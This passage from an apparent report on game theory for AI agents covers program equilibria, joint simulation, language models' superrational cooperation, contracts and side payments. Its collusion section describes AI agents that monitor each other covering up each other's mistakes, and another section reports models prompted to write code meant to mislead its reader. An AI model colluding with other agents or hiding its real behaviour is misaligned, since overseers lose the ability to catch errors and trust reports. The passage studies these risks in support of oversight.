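| 1/3 | 3 | 2.33 | 3, by always cooperating |
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 3.02, by cooperating 83% of the time |
| 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 3.13, by cooperating half the time |

The limit depends on the payoffs. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Oesterheld, 2022) uses a game in which a lone defector gets 4 instead of 5, and the program works there for any positive ε up to 2/3. In that game, Bob gains 1 by defecting whatever Alice does, so randomising gives him no extra advantage.

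The equilibrium also requires simulation to be free. If each simulation cost Alice a small fee, she could submit a program that always cooperates. Bob's program would simulate hers and cooperate in response, so she would still get 3 and save the fee. But if Bob expected her to submit that program, he would defect. Alice had the same problem when she paid for predictions in the trust game.

Filan objected that, even without a fee, the program cooperates with one that always cooperates, although it could get 5 by defecting. Oesterheld replied that an opponent who looks naive may not be. Bob could choose at random between a program that always cooperates and one that cooperates only with programs that cooperate with the first. If Alice's program defected against the first, the second would defect against Alice's program.

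### Programs that look for proofs

A program can also try to prove what the other will do without running it. The simplest such program cooperates if it finds a proof that the other program cooperates with it, and defects otherwise. Two copies of this program cooperate, avoiding the endless loop in which each waits for the other's decision. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic. If a proof system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then it can prove the statement itself. Here, a proof that the programs cooperate would make them cooperate, so such a proof exists, and both programs find it if they search long enough.

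The outcome depends on what the program tries to prove. Duclaux and colleagues also analyse its mirror image, a seemingly more trusting program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program defects. Two copies of it defect against each other, because finding a proof that they defect makes them defect. Against the first program, the mirror image cooperates and gets exploited. Duclaux and colleagues proved these results in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

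Alice and Bob can cooperate without choosing the same method. Oesterheld proved that his simulating program cooperates with several programs that use proofs, although none of them cooperates with the program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. One of the proof-based programs is designed to exploit opponents that always cooperate. It cooperates with the simulating program only if it tolerates the small chance ε that the simulating program cooperates with a defector.

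Simulation is probably more practical than proof for current AI agents. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, note that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network. But Oesterheld's original program supports only a limited range of outcomes for two players, and it generally doesn't work for three or more. Cooper and colleagues generalise it to support a much wider range. They prove a folk theorem for programs that share a source of random numbers, and show that without this shared source, simulation cannot support every outcome that Tennenholtz's exact copies can.

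### Watching a simulation together

Instead of each running its own simulation, the agents could also watch one together, with a trusted device showing them a simulation of their meeting before they act. A single simulation changes nothing in the prisoner's dilemma. An agent that has just watched one knows it is now in the real meeting, where nobody will react to what it does, so it defects.

In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) therefore give the simulated agents the same device. Before each meeting, real or simulated, the device runs a further simulation with probability p; otherwise it runs none. The agents see everything that happened in the simulations nested below their own meeting, but cannot tell whether their own meeting is real. Only the real meeting affects the payoffs.

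Kovařík and colleagues prove that this is strategically equivalent to playing the same game repeatedly. The innermost simulation, where the device stopped simulating further, corresponds to the first round, and the real meeting corresponds to the last. After any round, another follows with probability p. Only the last round counts, but the agents never know which round is last, so they have to treat each one as if it might be. The probability that a given round is the last equals the weight that round would have in a repeated game whose payoffs are multiplied by p after each round.

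To see how this supports cooperation, suppose that both agents cooperate until they see a defection and then always defect. An agent that defects gets 5 if its meeting is real, which has probability 1 − p, and otherwise ends up with 1. Its average is 5 − 4p, so defecting is no better than cooperating, which gets 3, if p is at least 1/2. Milder agents need a higher p, such as at least 2/3 for tit for tat, which copies the other agent's previous move. Oesterheld's simulating program resembles tit for tat and has the same limit, since ε corresponds to 1 − p.

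The device also works in the trust game. If Alice's agent walks out whenever it has seen a theft, Bob's agent averages 100(1 − p) by stealing and 20 by being honest, so it is honest if p is at least 4/5. That is also how often Alice had to check Bob when she paid for predictions. Both players then get 20. At p = 4/5, the device runs four simulations on average. If each cost 2, the players' combined payoff would fall from 40 to 32, compared with 37.6 when Alice buys her own predictions at the same price. Joint simulation is better in the trust game only if running the agents is cheap.

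Because of this equivalence, mutual simulation has the same weaknesses as repeated games. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, and so are unfair deals. In an example from Kovařík and colleagues, one agent must accept being exploited whenever the number of simulations below it is divisible by 10, and the other punishes any refusal. A fixed limit on the number of simulations also destroys cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. If everyone knows that the device runs exactly 100 simulations, an agent that has seen all 100 knows that its meeting is real and defects. Cooperation then unravels level by level, as it did when an agent could recognise the last possible round of testing.

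The agents must also be unable to tell a simulation from reality. Kovařík and colleagues describe a case where this is easy to arrange. Two donors each let a third party donate up to $100,000 to a charity on their behalf, and each submits a program that decides the amount. The programs receive only a list of numbers from earlier simulations, and nothing else that could reveal whether a run is simulated. If the agents had to pay from their owners' online bank accounts, the third party would have to build convincing copies of the banks' systems.

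### Agents that leak information or think alike

Cooperation doesn't always require full access to the other agent. *Game Theory with Translucent Players* (2018), by Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass, drops the usual assumption that a player can switch strategies without affecting what the other does. A translucent player believes that the other might learn of a change of plan and respond to it. An AI agent's change of plan could leak through a log file or a partial view of its code. Suppose Alice plans to cooperate, and believes that if she switched to defecting, Bob would find out with probability t and defect as well. Switching would earn her 5 − 4t on average, so she prefers to cooperate if t is above 1/2. The theory takes such beliefs as given, so an analyst would still have to find out how much the agents actually reveal.

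Agents may also cooperate because they expect to reason in the same way. If Alice's and Bob's agents run on the same language model, each might conclude that the other will probably make the same decision it does. Douglas Hofstadter called this reasoning superrationality. It is controversial because one agent's choice doesn't cause the other's. An agent that follows evidential decision theory treats its own choice as evidence about what the other will do, while one that follows causal decision theory considers only the effects of its choice, and so defects even against a near-copy.

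Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, turn the first view into an equilibrium concept. An agent that considers changing its strategy assumes that the other will make the same change with probability b. At b = 0, this gives an ordinary Nash equilibrium. At b = 1, the agents choose whatever would be best if both did it. In their prisoner's dilemma, full cooperation is the only equilibrium of this kind once b is above 1/2. The concept covers only symmetric games, in which the players have the same options and payoffs, so it doesn't apply directly to the trust game, where Alice can't steal and Bob can't walk out.

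### How language models respond to similarity

Kundu and colleagues tested whether language models reason this way. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, they told each of nine models how similar it was to the other player, on a scale from 0% to 100%, and collected ten decisions for each setting. Without this information, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time.

| Models | Response to a higher similarity score |
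|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Always defected at 0% and always cooperated from somewhere between 60% and 80% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but never at 100% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Always defected |
| GPT-4o | Chose almost at random, cooperating slightly more as the score rose |

The models' written reasoning mostly concerned their own payoff and rarely gave the common good as a reason. When scores were high, up to 96% of it contained superrational arguments. GPT-5.4 mini tended to treat the other agent as a separate decision-maker that it could not influence, and so defected even at 100%. Across the study's five games, cooperation was hardest to achieve with more than two players.

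Kundu and colleagues told the models that the score came from one of ten tests, including moral dilemmas, personality questions and, as a control, random coin tosses, but the choice of test hardly affected how much the models cooperated. Only DeepSeek and Gemma recognised that agreement on coin tosses or die rolls means nothing, and even they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%. Anyone who could supply a false score could therefore trick many of these models into cooperating and then exploit them.

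In another experiment, five of the models played each other using scores from real tests. Kundu and colleagues calculated some scores from how often the models agreed, and let the models estimate other scores after reading each other's answers and reasoning. The payoff was 1 for mutual defection and 2 for mutual cooperation.

| Source of the score | Average payoff, calculated score | Average payoff, models' own estimate |
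|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Personality questions | 1.71 | 1.63 |
| Decision-theory puzzles | 1.43 | 1.55 |
| Expert knowledge | 1.02 | 1.62 |

In the last row, cooperation depended heavily on how similarity was measured. The models gave very different answers to the expert questions, so their calculated similarity scores were low and nearly all of them defected. But when the models judged each other's reasoning, they still rated themselves as similar and often cooperated.

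### Language models that write programs for each other to read

Program games work in practice only if agents can understand each other's code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave 12 language models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time. Replacing every name in the code with a meaningless string only lowered its accuracy to 84%. Strategies that randomise were significantly harder to predict. Much better models are now available and would probably be more accurate, but real agents are far longer and messier than these short scripts.

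Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had one model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other in two games. One was the prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 as above. The other was the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid and can take coins that belong to the other. Each match had ten stages. At every stage, each side wrote a new program after reading the other's previous one, and the programs could also read each other while they played. They ran every pairing ten times, with three kinds of instructions: to earn as much as possible, to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, or to use deception where it helps.

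Only the deceptive agents often wrote code meant to mislead its reader, but they did not earn much more than their opponents. The cooperative agents lost only a moderate amount to the other two kinds. Programs read each other's code most in the first stage and much less afterwards, when the agents adapted mainly by rewriting their programs between rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma, they converged on simple programs similar to tit for tat, which respond to the other side's past moves and have little need to read its code.

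Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested which kind of agent would spread by simulating a population in which agents that earn more become more common. In the Coin Game, agents that maximised their own payoff took over. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. The evidence suggests that language models can write conditional strategies that resist exploitation, but that readable code doesn't guarantee they will cooperate.

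### When cooperation between agents is collusion

Duclaux and colleagues object that the agents' owners or overseers may not want them to cooperate. Suppose a company uses two AI agents to check each other's work and report each other's mistakes. Each agent may be tempted to report the other, but both do better if neither does. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation means covering up each other's mistakes.

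Duclaux and colleagues studied eight programs, including ones that always cooperate, always defect, simulate the other program or look for proofs. With full access to each other's code, the programs had equilibria with full cooperation, partial cooperation and no cooperation. The researchers then simulated populations in which the more successful programs spread. Every population they tried ended up fully cooperative, although mutual defection was still an equilibrium.

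They next gave the programs only partial information about each other. Transparency is the share of uncertainty about the other program's identity that this information removes. Each program also had a caution level, which is how sure it must be of facing a suitable partner before it cooperates. When the information was about how the other program behaves and the caution level was 0.8, every equilibrium was mutual defection at 47% transparency. At 48%, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it.

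| Caution level | Transparency needed, information about behaviour | Transparency needed, information about code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14% | 7% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

Hiding most of an agent's code may therefore fail to prevent collusion if the agents are not very cautious. The exact figures depend on which programs Duclaux and colleagues included, and nobody has yet measured such thresholds for language models.

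If each agent could secretly behave differently without changing anything the other can observe, neither could reward or punish the other for what it really does. Duclaux and colleagues prove that the pure-strategy equilibria then produce the same outcomes as in the original game. This suggests that an overseer who wants agents to report each other should hide whatever would let one agent verify that the other will stay silent.

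Readable code may also help the overseer. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner argue that regulators and security teams can audit such code, which they can't easily do with the internal workings of a neural network. This is a good reason to let the overseer read the code, but not to let the agents read each other's. The argument also relies on the overseer noticing code that is meant to mislead, which the deceptive agents in their experiments wrote.

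Agents may still be able to collude when their code is hidden. Those that run on the same model may cooperate just because they know they share it, and Kundu and colleagues warn that similar agents could collude against users. An overseer could reduce this risk by pairing agents built on different models and not telling them what they are interacting with.

### Choosing between one-way and two-way prediction

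One-way and two-way prediction differ in which agents must let themselves be predicted and in which outcomes are possible. The table assumes that one-way predictions cost 2 and two-way predictions are free.

| | Alice predicts Bob's exact action | Alice predicts Bob's probabilities | Alice's and Bob's programs read each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose agent is open to inspection | Bob's | Bob's | Both |
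| Can Alice be a person? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | Up to 3, 3, or a lopsided deal |
| Trust game | 17.6, 20 or 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Up to 20, 20, or anything else in the triangle |

In the trust game, only Bob can cheat, so his agent has nothing to learn from simulating Alice's. It is usually enough for Alice's agent to predict Bob's, if the prediction reveals his exact action, and Alice can keep her own plans private. In the prisoner's dilemma, either player can cheat, so each must make its cooperation depend on the other's.

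However, only one of the two programs has to simulate the other. Oesterheld pointed out to Filan that if Alice publishes her program before Bob writes his, hers can run his and copy its move. Bob then does best to submit a program that cooperates, and the simulation won't loop forever as long as his program doesn't run hers. But Bob still has to be able to read Alice's program and be sure that she will use it, so both sides have to reveal something.

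If two-way access lets each agent predict the other's exact actions, it exposes Alice's passwords and price limits as well as Bob's. In a zero-sum deal, the agents have nothing to gain from predicting each other. Oesterheld gives the example of trading programs, which their owners usually keep secret from competitors.

Joint simulation reduces the exposure, because the agents see only each other's behaviour and only the third party running the device needs the code. Kovařík and colleagues suggest that cryptography might let the players run the simulation together without a third party. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* instead uses programs that can release private information depending on the other side's program. Bob's agent could then show Alice's agent the information it needs only if the code of Alice's agent commits it to using that information acceptably.

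## Using promised payments instead of prediction

Bob can also win Alice's trust without letting anyone examine his agent, by binding himself to pay her if the agent steals. This promise changes the payoff table before anyone plays.

### The bond in the trust game

If Alice trusts Bob's agent and it defects, Bob gets 100. If he has promised to pay her 81 when that happens, he keeps only 19, less than the 20 he gets from an honest agent. He therefore sends an honest agent, Alice trusts it, and each gets 20. Bob never has to make the payment, because his agent doesn't defect. The total is the full 40, compared with 37.6 when Alice can predict the agent's exact action at c = 2, and 0 when she can predict only the probabilities.

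Private randomness doesn't help Bob here. An agent that cooperates with probability q earns him 20q + 19(1 − q), so any theft lowers his average. The size of the promise matters more:

| Bob promises | Alice, Bob after a theft | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −100, 100 | Bob would steal, so Alice walks out |
| 50 | −50, 50 | The same |
| 81 | −19, 19 | Bob does better by being honest |
| 101 | 1, −1 | Alice also gains by trusting, whatever the agent does |

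With a promised payment of 81, Alice still has to believe that Bob knows his own interest. If she thought his agent was more likely than not to steal, she would walk out, and Bob would have no reason to prove her wrong. With a promised payment above 100, the equilibrium in which she walks out no longer exists.

A promise that covers only half of Alice's loss can be worse than no promise. Suppose Bob promises 50 and Alice can also buy exact predictions at c = 2. She then loses only 50 from a theft, so theft must be twice as likely before a prediction is worth buying, and Bob's agent defects 4% of the time instead of 2%. Alice averages 17.2 instead of 17.6, while Bob still gets 20.

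It also matters who makes the promise. In their 2024 paper on optimal commitments, Sauerberg and Oesterheld give the payment that a leader must offer to make a follower choose a particular action. This payment is the most the follower could get from any other action, minus what he gets from the chosen one. If Alice commits to trusting Bob, she must offer him 100 − 20 = 80 for cooperating. Bob's promise is for the same amount, but Alice would have to pay hers every time the agent was honest, which would leave her with −60.

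### What a promise needs

Unlike prediction, Bob's promise doesn't require access to the agent, so he can keep his code, passwords and price limits secret. The promise also still works if he updates the agent after signing or if the agent can recognise tests, because the payment depends on what the agent does in the real deal.

However, the promise needs enforcement, a reliable record of what happened, and money to pay with. In *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2005, Jackson and Wilkie (2000) list reputation, a bond held by a third party, and the courts as ways to enforce such promises. They add that a court may refuse to enforce a promise that depends only on what the promiser does, because the other side has given nothing in exchange. Bob's promise also depends on Alice lending the money, so a court should be more likely to enforce it.

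Imperfect enforcement raises the amount Bob has to promise. If Alice can prove a theft and collect in only three out of four cases, the promise has to exceed 80 ÷ 0.75, or about 107. That is more than the agent could steal, so a thief with no other money could not pay it. Bob would have to deposit the money before the deal.

If the record wrongly shows theft by an honest agent 2% of the time, a promise to pay 107 costs Bob about 2.1 on average. Alice may also be tempted to fake the evidence. The promise doesn't cover harm that leaves no record, such as an inflated fee Alice can't recognise.

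A sufficient promise is worth up to $2,400 more per deal than exact prediction at c = 2, so the parties can spend up to that much on contracts, deposits and disputes before prediction becomes the better choice. Prediction is also the natural fallback when Bob is anonymous, has no funds or lives where Alice can't sue him.

### When both sides make promises at once

Economists long expected bargaining over such payments to lead to efficient outcomes, an idea they trace to Ronald Coase. If Bob's action harms Alice more than it benefits him, she can pay him not to take it, and both gain. Jackson and Wilkie show that the outcome can still be inefficient when both players make their promises simultaneously, even if contracts cost nothing and everyone knows all the payoffs.

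In their main example, each player can contribute to something that benefits both:

| | Bob contributes | Bob holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Alice contributes | 2, 2 | −1, 4 |
| Alice holds back | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose Alice and Bob each promise to pay the other 2 for contributing. Neither then gains by holding back, and the two payments cancel out. But if Bob makes this promise, Alice can do better by promising him slightly more than 1 for every contribution, whether his or her own. Contributing would cost her an extra payment, so she holds back. Bob still contributes, because her payment just covers his loss of 1. She gets almost 3 and he gets almost nothing, so the total falls from 4 to 3.

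Jackson and Wilkie give a test for whether promises can support an outcome. A player's solo payoff is the most they could secure if only they could make promises. In a two-player game, the outcome must give each player at least their solo payoff, because either can cancel the other's promise by promising the same amount back. In the example, both solo payoffs are 3 and no outcome gives the players a total of 6, so it fails the test. The prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 also fails, because each solo payoff is 4. If the payoff for defecting against a cooperator falls from 5 to 4, each solo payoff is only 3, and promises can support full cooperation.

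Promises can even eliminate a good equilibrium that a game already had. Jackson and Wilkie describe a game where both players get 2 in an efficient equilibrium, but each could secure 3 by paying to change how the other plays. No equilibrium of the original game survives.

The trust game passes their test. Alice's solo payoff is 0, because bribing Bob to be honest would cost her too much, and Bob's is 20. Their full condition also depends on the promises needed to support an outcome, and honest cooperation meets it if Bob promises 80. Mutual distrust does not meet it, because Bob would get 0 when he could secure 20. So promises are safe in the trust game even if Alice can make them too, mainly because only Bob can cheat.

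Promises can work in many of the other games if a third party is added. Jackson and Wilkie prove that, with three or more players, promises can support any outcome in which everyone does at least as well as in some equilibrium of the original game. Suppose Alice promises to pay Bob and an escrow agent a large sum M each if she breaks her word. To cancel this penalty, Bob would have to promise her 2M but would receive only M. The argument assumes that the escrow agent sides with neither of them.

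### Reaching the best total in small steps

Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments*, solve the two-player problem without a third party to hold a bond, though something must still enforce the promises. The players make promises in rounds. In each round, a player can add promised payments for each possible outcome, up to a small cap, payable to the other player or to nobody. Both players see the promises and vote on whether to continue. As soon as either votes to stop, they play the game with all the promises made so far.

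Their example has these payoffs, with Alice and Bob as the players:

| | Bob chooses A | Bob chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Alice chooses A | 0, 0 | −2, −2 |
| Alice chooses B | −2, −2 | 10, −3 |

Without promises, both choose A and get 0. The best total is 7, which they get if both choose B, but Alice has to compensate Bob. With a single unlimited promise, she would offer too little. If she chooses B, Bob's alternative is to choose A and get −2, so a promised payment of 1 is enough to stop him from switching. He would then end up with −2, which is worse than the 0 he gets without promises.

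With a cap of 1, Alice instead promises Bob 1 for the outcome where both choose B, in each of six consecutive rounds. The payoffs for that outcome change from (10, −3) to (8, −1) after two rounds and (4, 3) after six. The players then stop making promises and both choose B. If either departs from this plan, they stop immediately and both choose A, which gives them nothing. Geffner and colleagues call this threat a punishment equilibrium. Alice would like to stop after two promises, when she would still get 8 if both chose B, but Bob would then choose A.

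The cap keeps the threat credible. Choosing B alone lowers a player's payoff by 2, so one round of promises capped at 1 can't make it attractive. With a cap of 3, Alice could promise Bob 2.5 for choosing B if she chooses A, and 1.5 if she also chooses B. He would then choose B whatever she did, leaving her with 8.5 and him with −1.5.

The general theorem covers any finite game with a non-degenerate equilibrium, roughly one that tiny changes to the payoffs cannot destroy. If the cap is small enough, the protocol can achieve every division of the highest possible total payoff that gives each player more than that equilibrium does. The theorem doesn't cover the trust game, because Bob is indifferent between his agents when Alice walks out, but his single promise is enough in that game.

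Making promises in small steps also works in the prisoner's dilemma that simultaneous promises could not solve. In each round, both players promise to destroy another 0.5 of their own payoff if they defect while the other cooperates. After five rounds, exploiting a cooperator gives 2.5 instead of 5. Mutual cooperation, which gives each player 3, is then stable, and neither player has to destroy anything.

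The theorem shows that the players can reach a good outcome but doesn't guarantee that they will. They still have to agree on how to divide the total, and Geffner and colleagues suggest a default such as an equal split. The number of rounds also grows as the cap shrinks, which would be more of a problem for human negotiators than for software.

Language models have used a simpler kind of contract with some success. In the *CoopEval* experiments, each model proposed payments between the players, and the models voted on the proposals, then played under the winning one. On a scale where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates, Tewolde and colleagues report an average of 0.80 with contracts and 0.07 without any mechanism. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 1.14, more than a full share, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was sometimes too generous, scored 0.56 and GPT-4o scored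 0.45. Much stronger models now exist, but an owner whose agent negotiates badly could still lose from a contract that raises the total payoff.

### Promises that make advice believable

Sometimes Alice needs honest information from Bob's agent more than honest conduct. In *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments*, Geffner (2026) studies an adviser who learns facts that a decision-maker doesn't know. Before the adviser learns them, either or both can promise payments that depend on the decision and on those facts, which are verified later.

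One of his examples is a shopkeeper who knows whether a product is defective. Suppose half the products are sound, the shop earns 5 from any sale, and the customer gains 10 from a sound product and loses 20 from a defective one. Without a guarantee, the shopkeeper would recommend everything, so the customer ignores the advice and buys nothing. If the shop promises to pay the customer 6 for a defective product, it loses money by selling one. The shopkeeper then recommends only sound products, so nobody ever collects on the guarantee, as with Bob's bond. The customer averages 5 and the shop 2.5.

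The decision-maker can promise payments too. A customer with a broken appliance might offer the technician a tip for a successful repair, so that the technician has less reason to recommend a replacement. Unlike the guarantee, the tip costs money when the repair succeeds.

A player can also promise to burn money, which means destroying it or paying it to someone outside the game. Geffner points out that a transfer leaves the players' total unchanged, while burning lowers it whenever the payment falls due. In the trust game, suppose again that software faults make 3% of honestly built agents steal. If Bob has promised Alice 81, the total averages 38.8. If he has promised to burn 81 instead, he is just as honest, but the total averages 36.4.

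The order of the promises also matters. In one of Geffner's games, two situations are equally likely, and the payoffs, with the adviser's first, are:

| | Decision 0 | Decision 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First situation | 4, 4 | 0, 0 |
| Second situation | 4, 0 | 0, 2 |

The adviser always wants decision 0, so the advice is worthless. The decision-maker chooses 0 anyway, and the total averages 6. Promises change the range of equilibrium totals as follows:

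| Who makes promises | Worst total | Best total |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 6 | 6 |
| Both at once | 5 or less | 6 |
| Adviser first, then decision-maker | 6 | 6 |
| Decision-maker first, then adviser | 2 | 6 |

In the equilibrium with a total of 5, the adviser promises to burn 5, and the decision-maker 12, if the decision is 0 in the second situation. The adviser then gives honest advice, which benefits the decision-maker. But the decision in the second situation becomes 1, which is worth 2 to the pair instead of 4. Withdrawing the promise wouldn't help the adviser, because the decision-maker would then ignore the advice and always choose 1 to avoid the risk of burning 12.

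Geffner proves that if the adviser promises first, the total never falls below what the best fixed decision would give. But the players may be unable to reach the highest total. In another of his games, they can get only 2.5 out of a possible 3. If the decision-maker promises first, an equilibrium with the highest total always exists, but there may also be much worse equilibria. A marketplace that needs to avoid bad outcomes should therefore let the adviser go first. If it can steer its users towards a good equilibrium, it should let the decision-maker go first.

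Geffner proves that finding the adviser's best promise is NP-hard even with two possible decisions, although it becomes easy if the adviser can commit to a lottery over promises and privately see the result. For ordinary games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld's 2024 paper gives fast methods for finding a leader's best combination of strategy and payments when there is one follower. With two or more followers who move simultaneously, the problem is NP-hard unless the leader can also send them signals that coordinate their actions.

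### Improving a game without predicting its outcome

Players may reject a fair deal because each expects to win without one. A safe Pareto improvement avoids this dispute by changing the game so that nobody does worse, however they would have played the original. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) gives the example of two countries that can each claim a seaway by sending a navy or making an announcement. If only one sends a navy, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both make announcements, each gets 2, and if both send navies, they go to war and each gets −10. The countries promise to write down their moves, reveal them together, and then take the real actions their agreement assigns to those moves, using public coin tosses where it calls for chance. Anyone can check afterwards that they did so. The agreement changes each payoff v to 0.6v + 2, so 5 stays the same,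 0 becomes 2, 2 becomes 3.2 and −10 becomes −4. (The paper prints −5.5 for the last, which doesn't fit its formula.) The guarantee assumes that players ignore actions that are always worse than another, and that they play the new game as they would have played the old one because it has the same structure.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, add promises to burn money, to pay each other, or to pay an outsider. To pay an outsider, the players sell a security before they play. They promise to carry out the outcome with the highest total, keep only what their written moves would have earned them, and pay the rest to the security's owner. They share the sale price whatever happens, so each player is certain to be better off, while the buyer bears the risk. The record must show the payments as well as the actions. In tests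 on 50,000 random two-player games of each size, payments between players made safe improvements much more common and more valuable than the earlier methods did. They also gave the players more to disagree about, because there are often several improvements and each player may prefer a different one.
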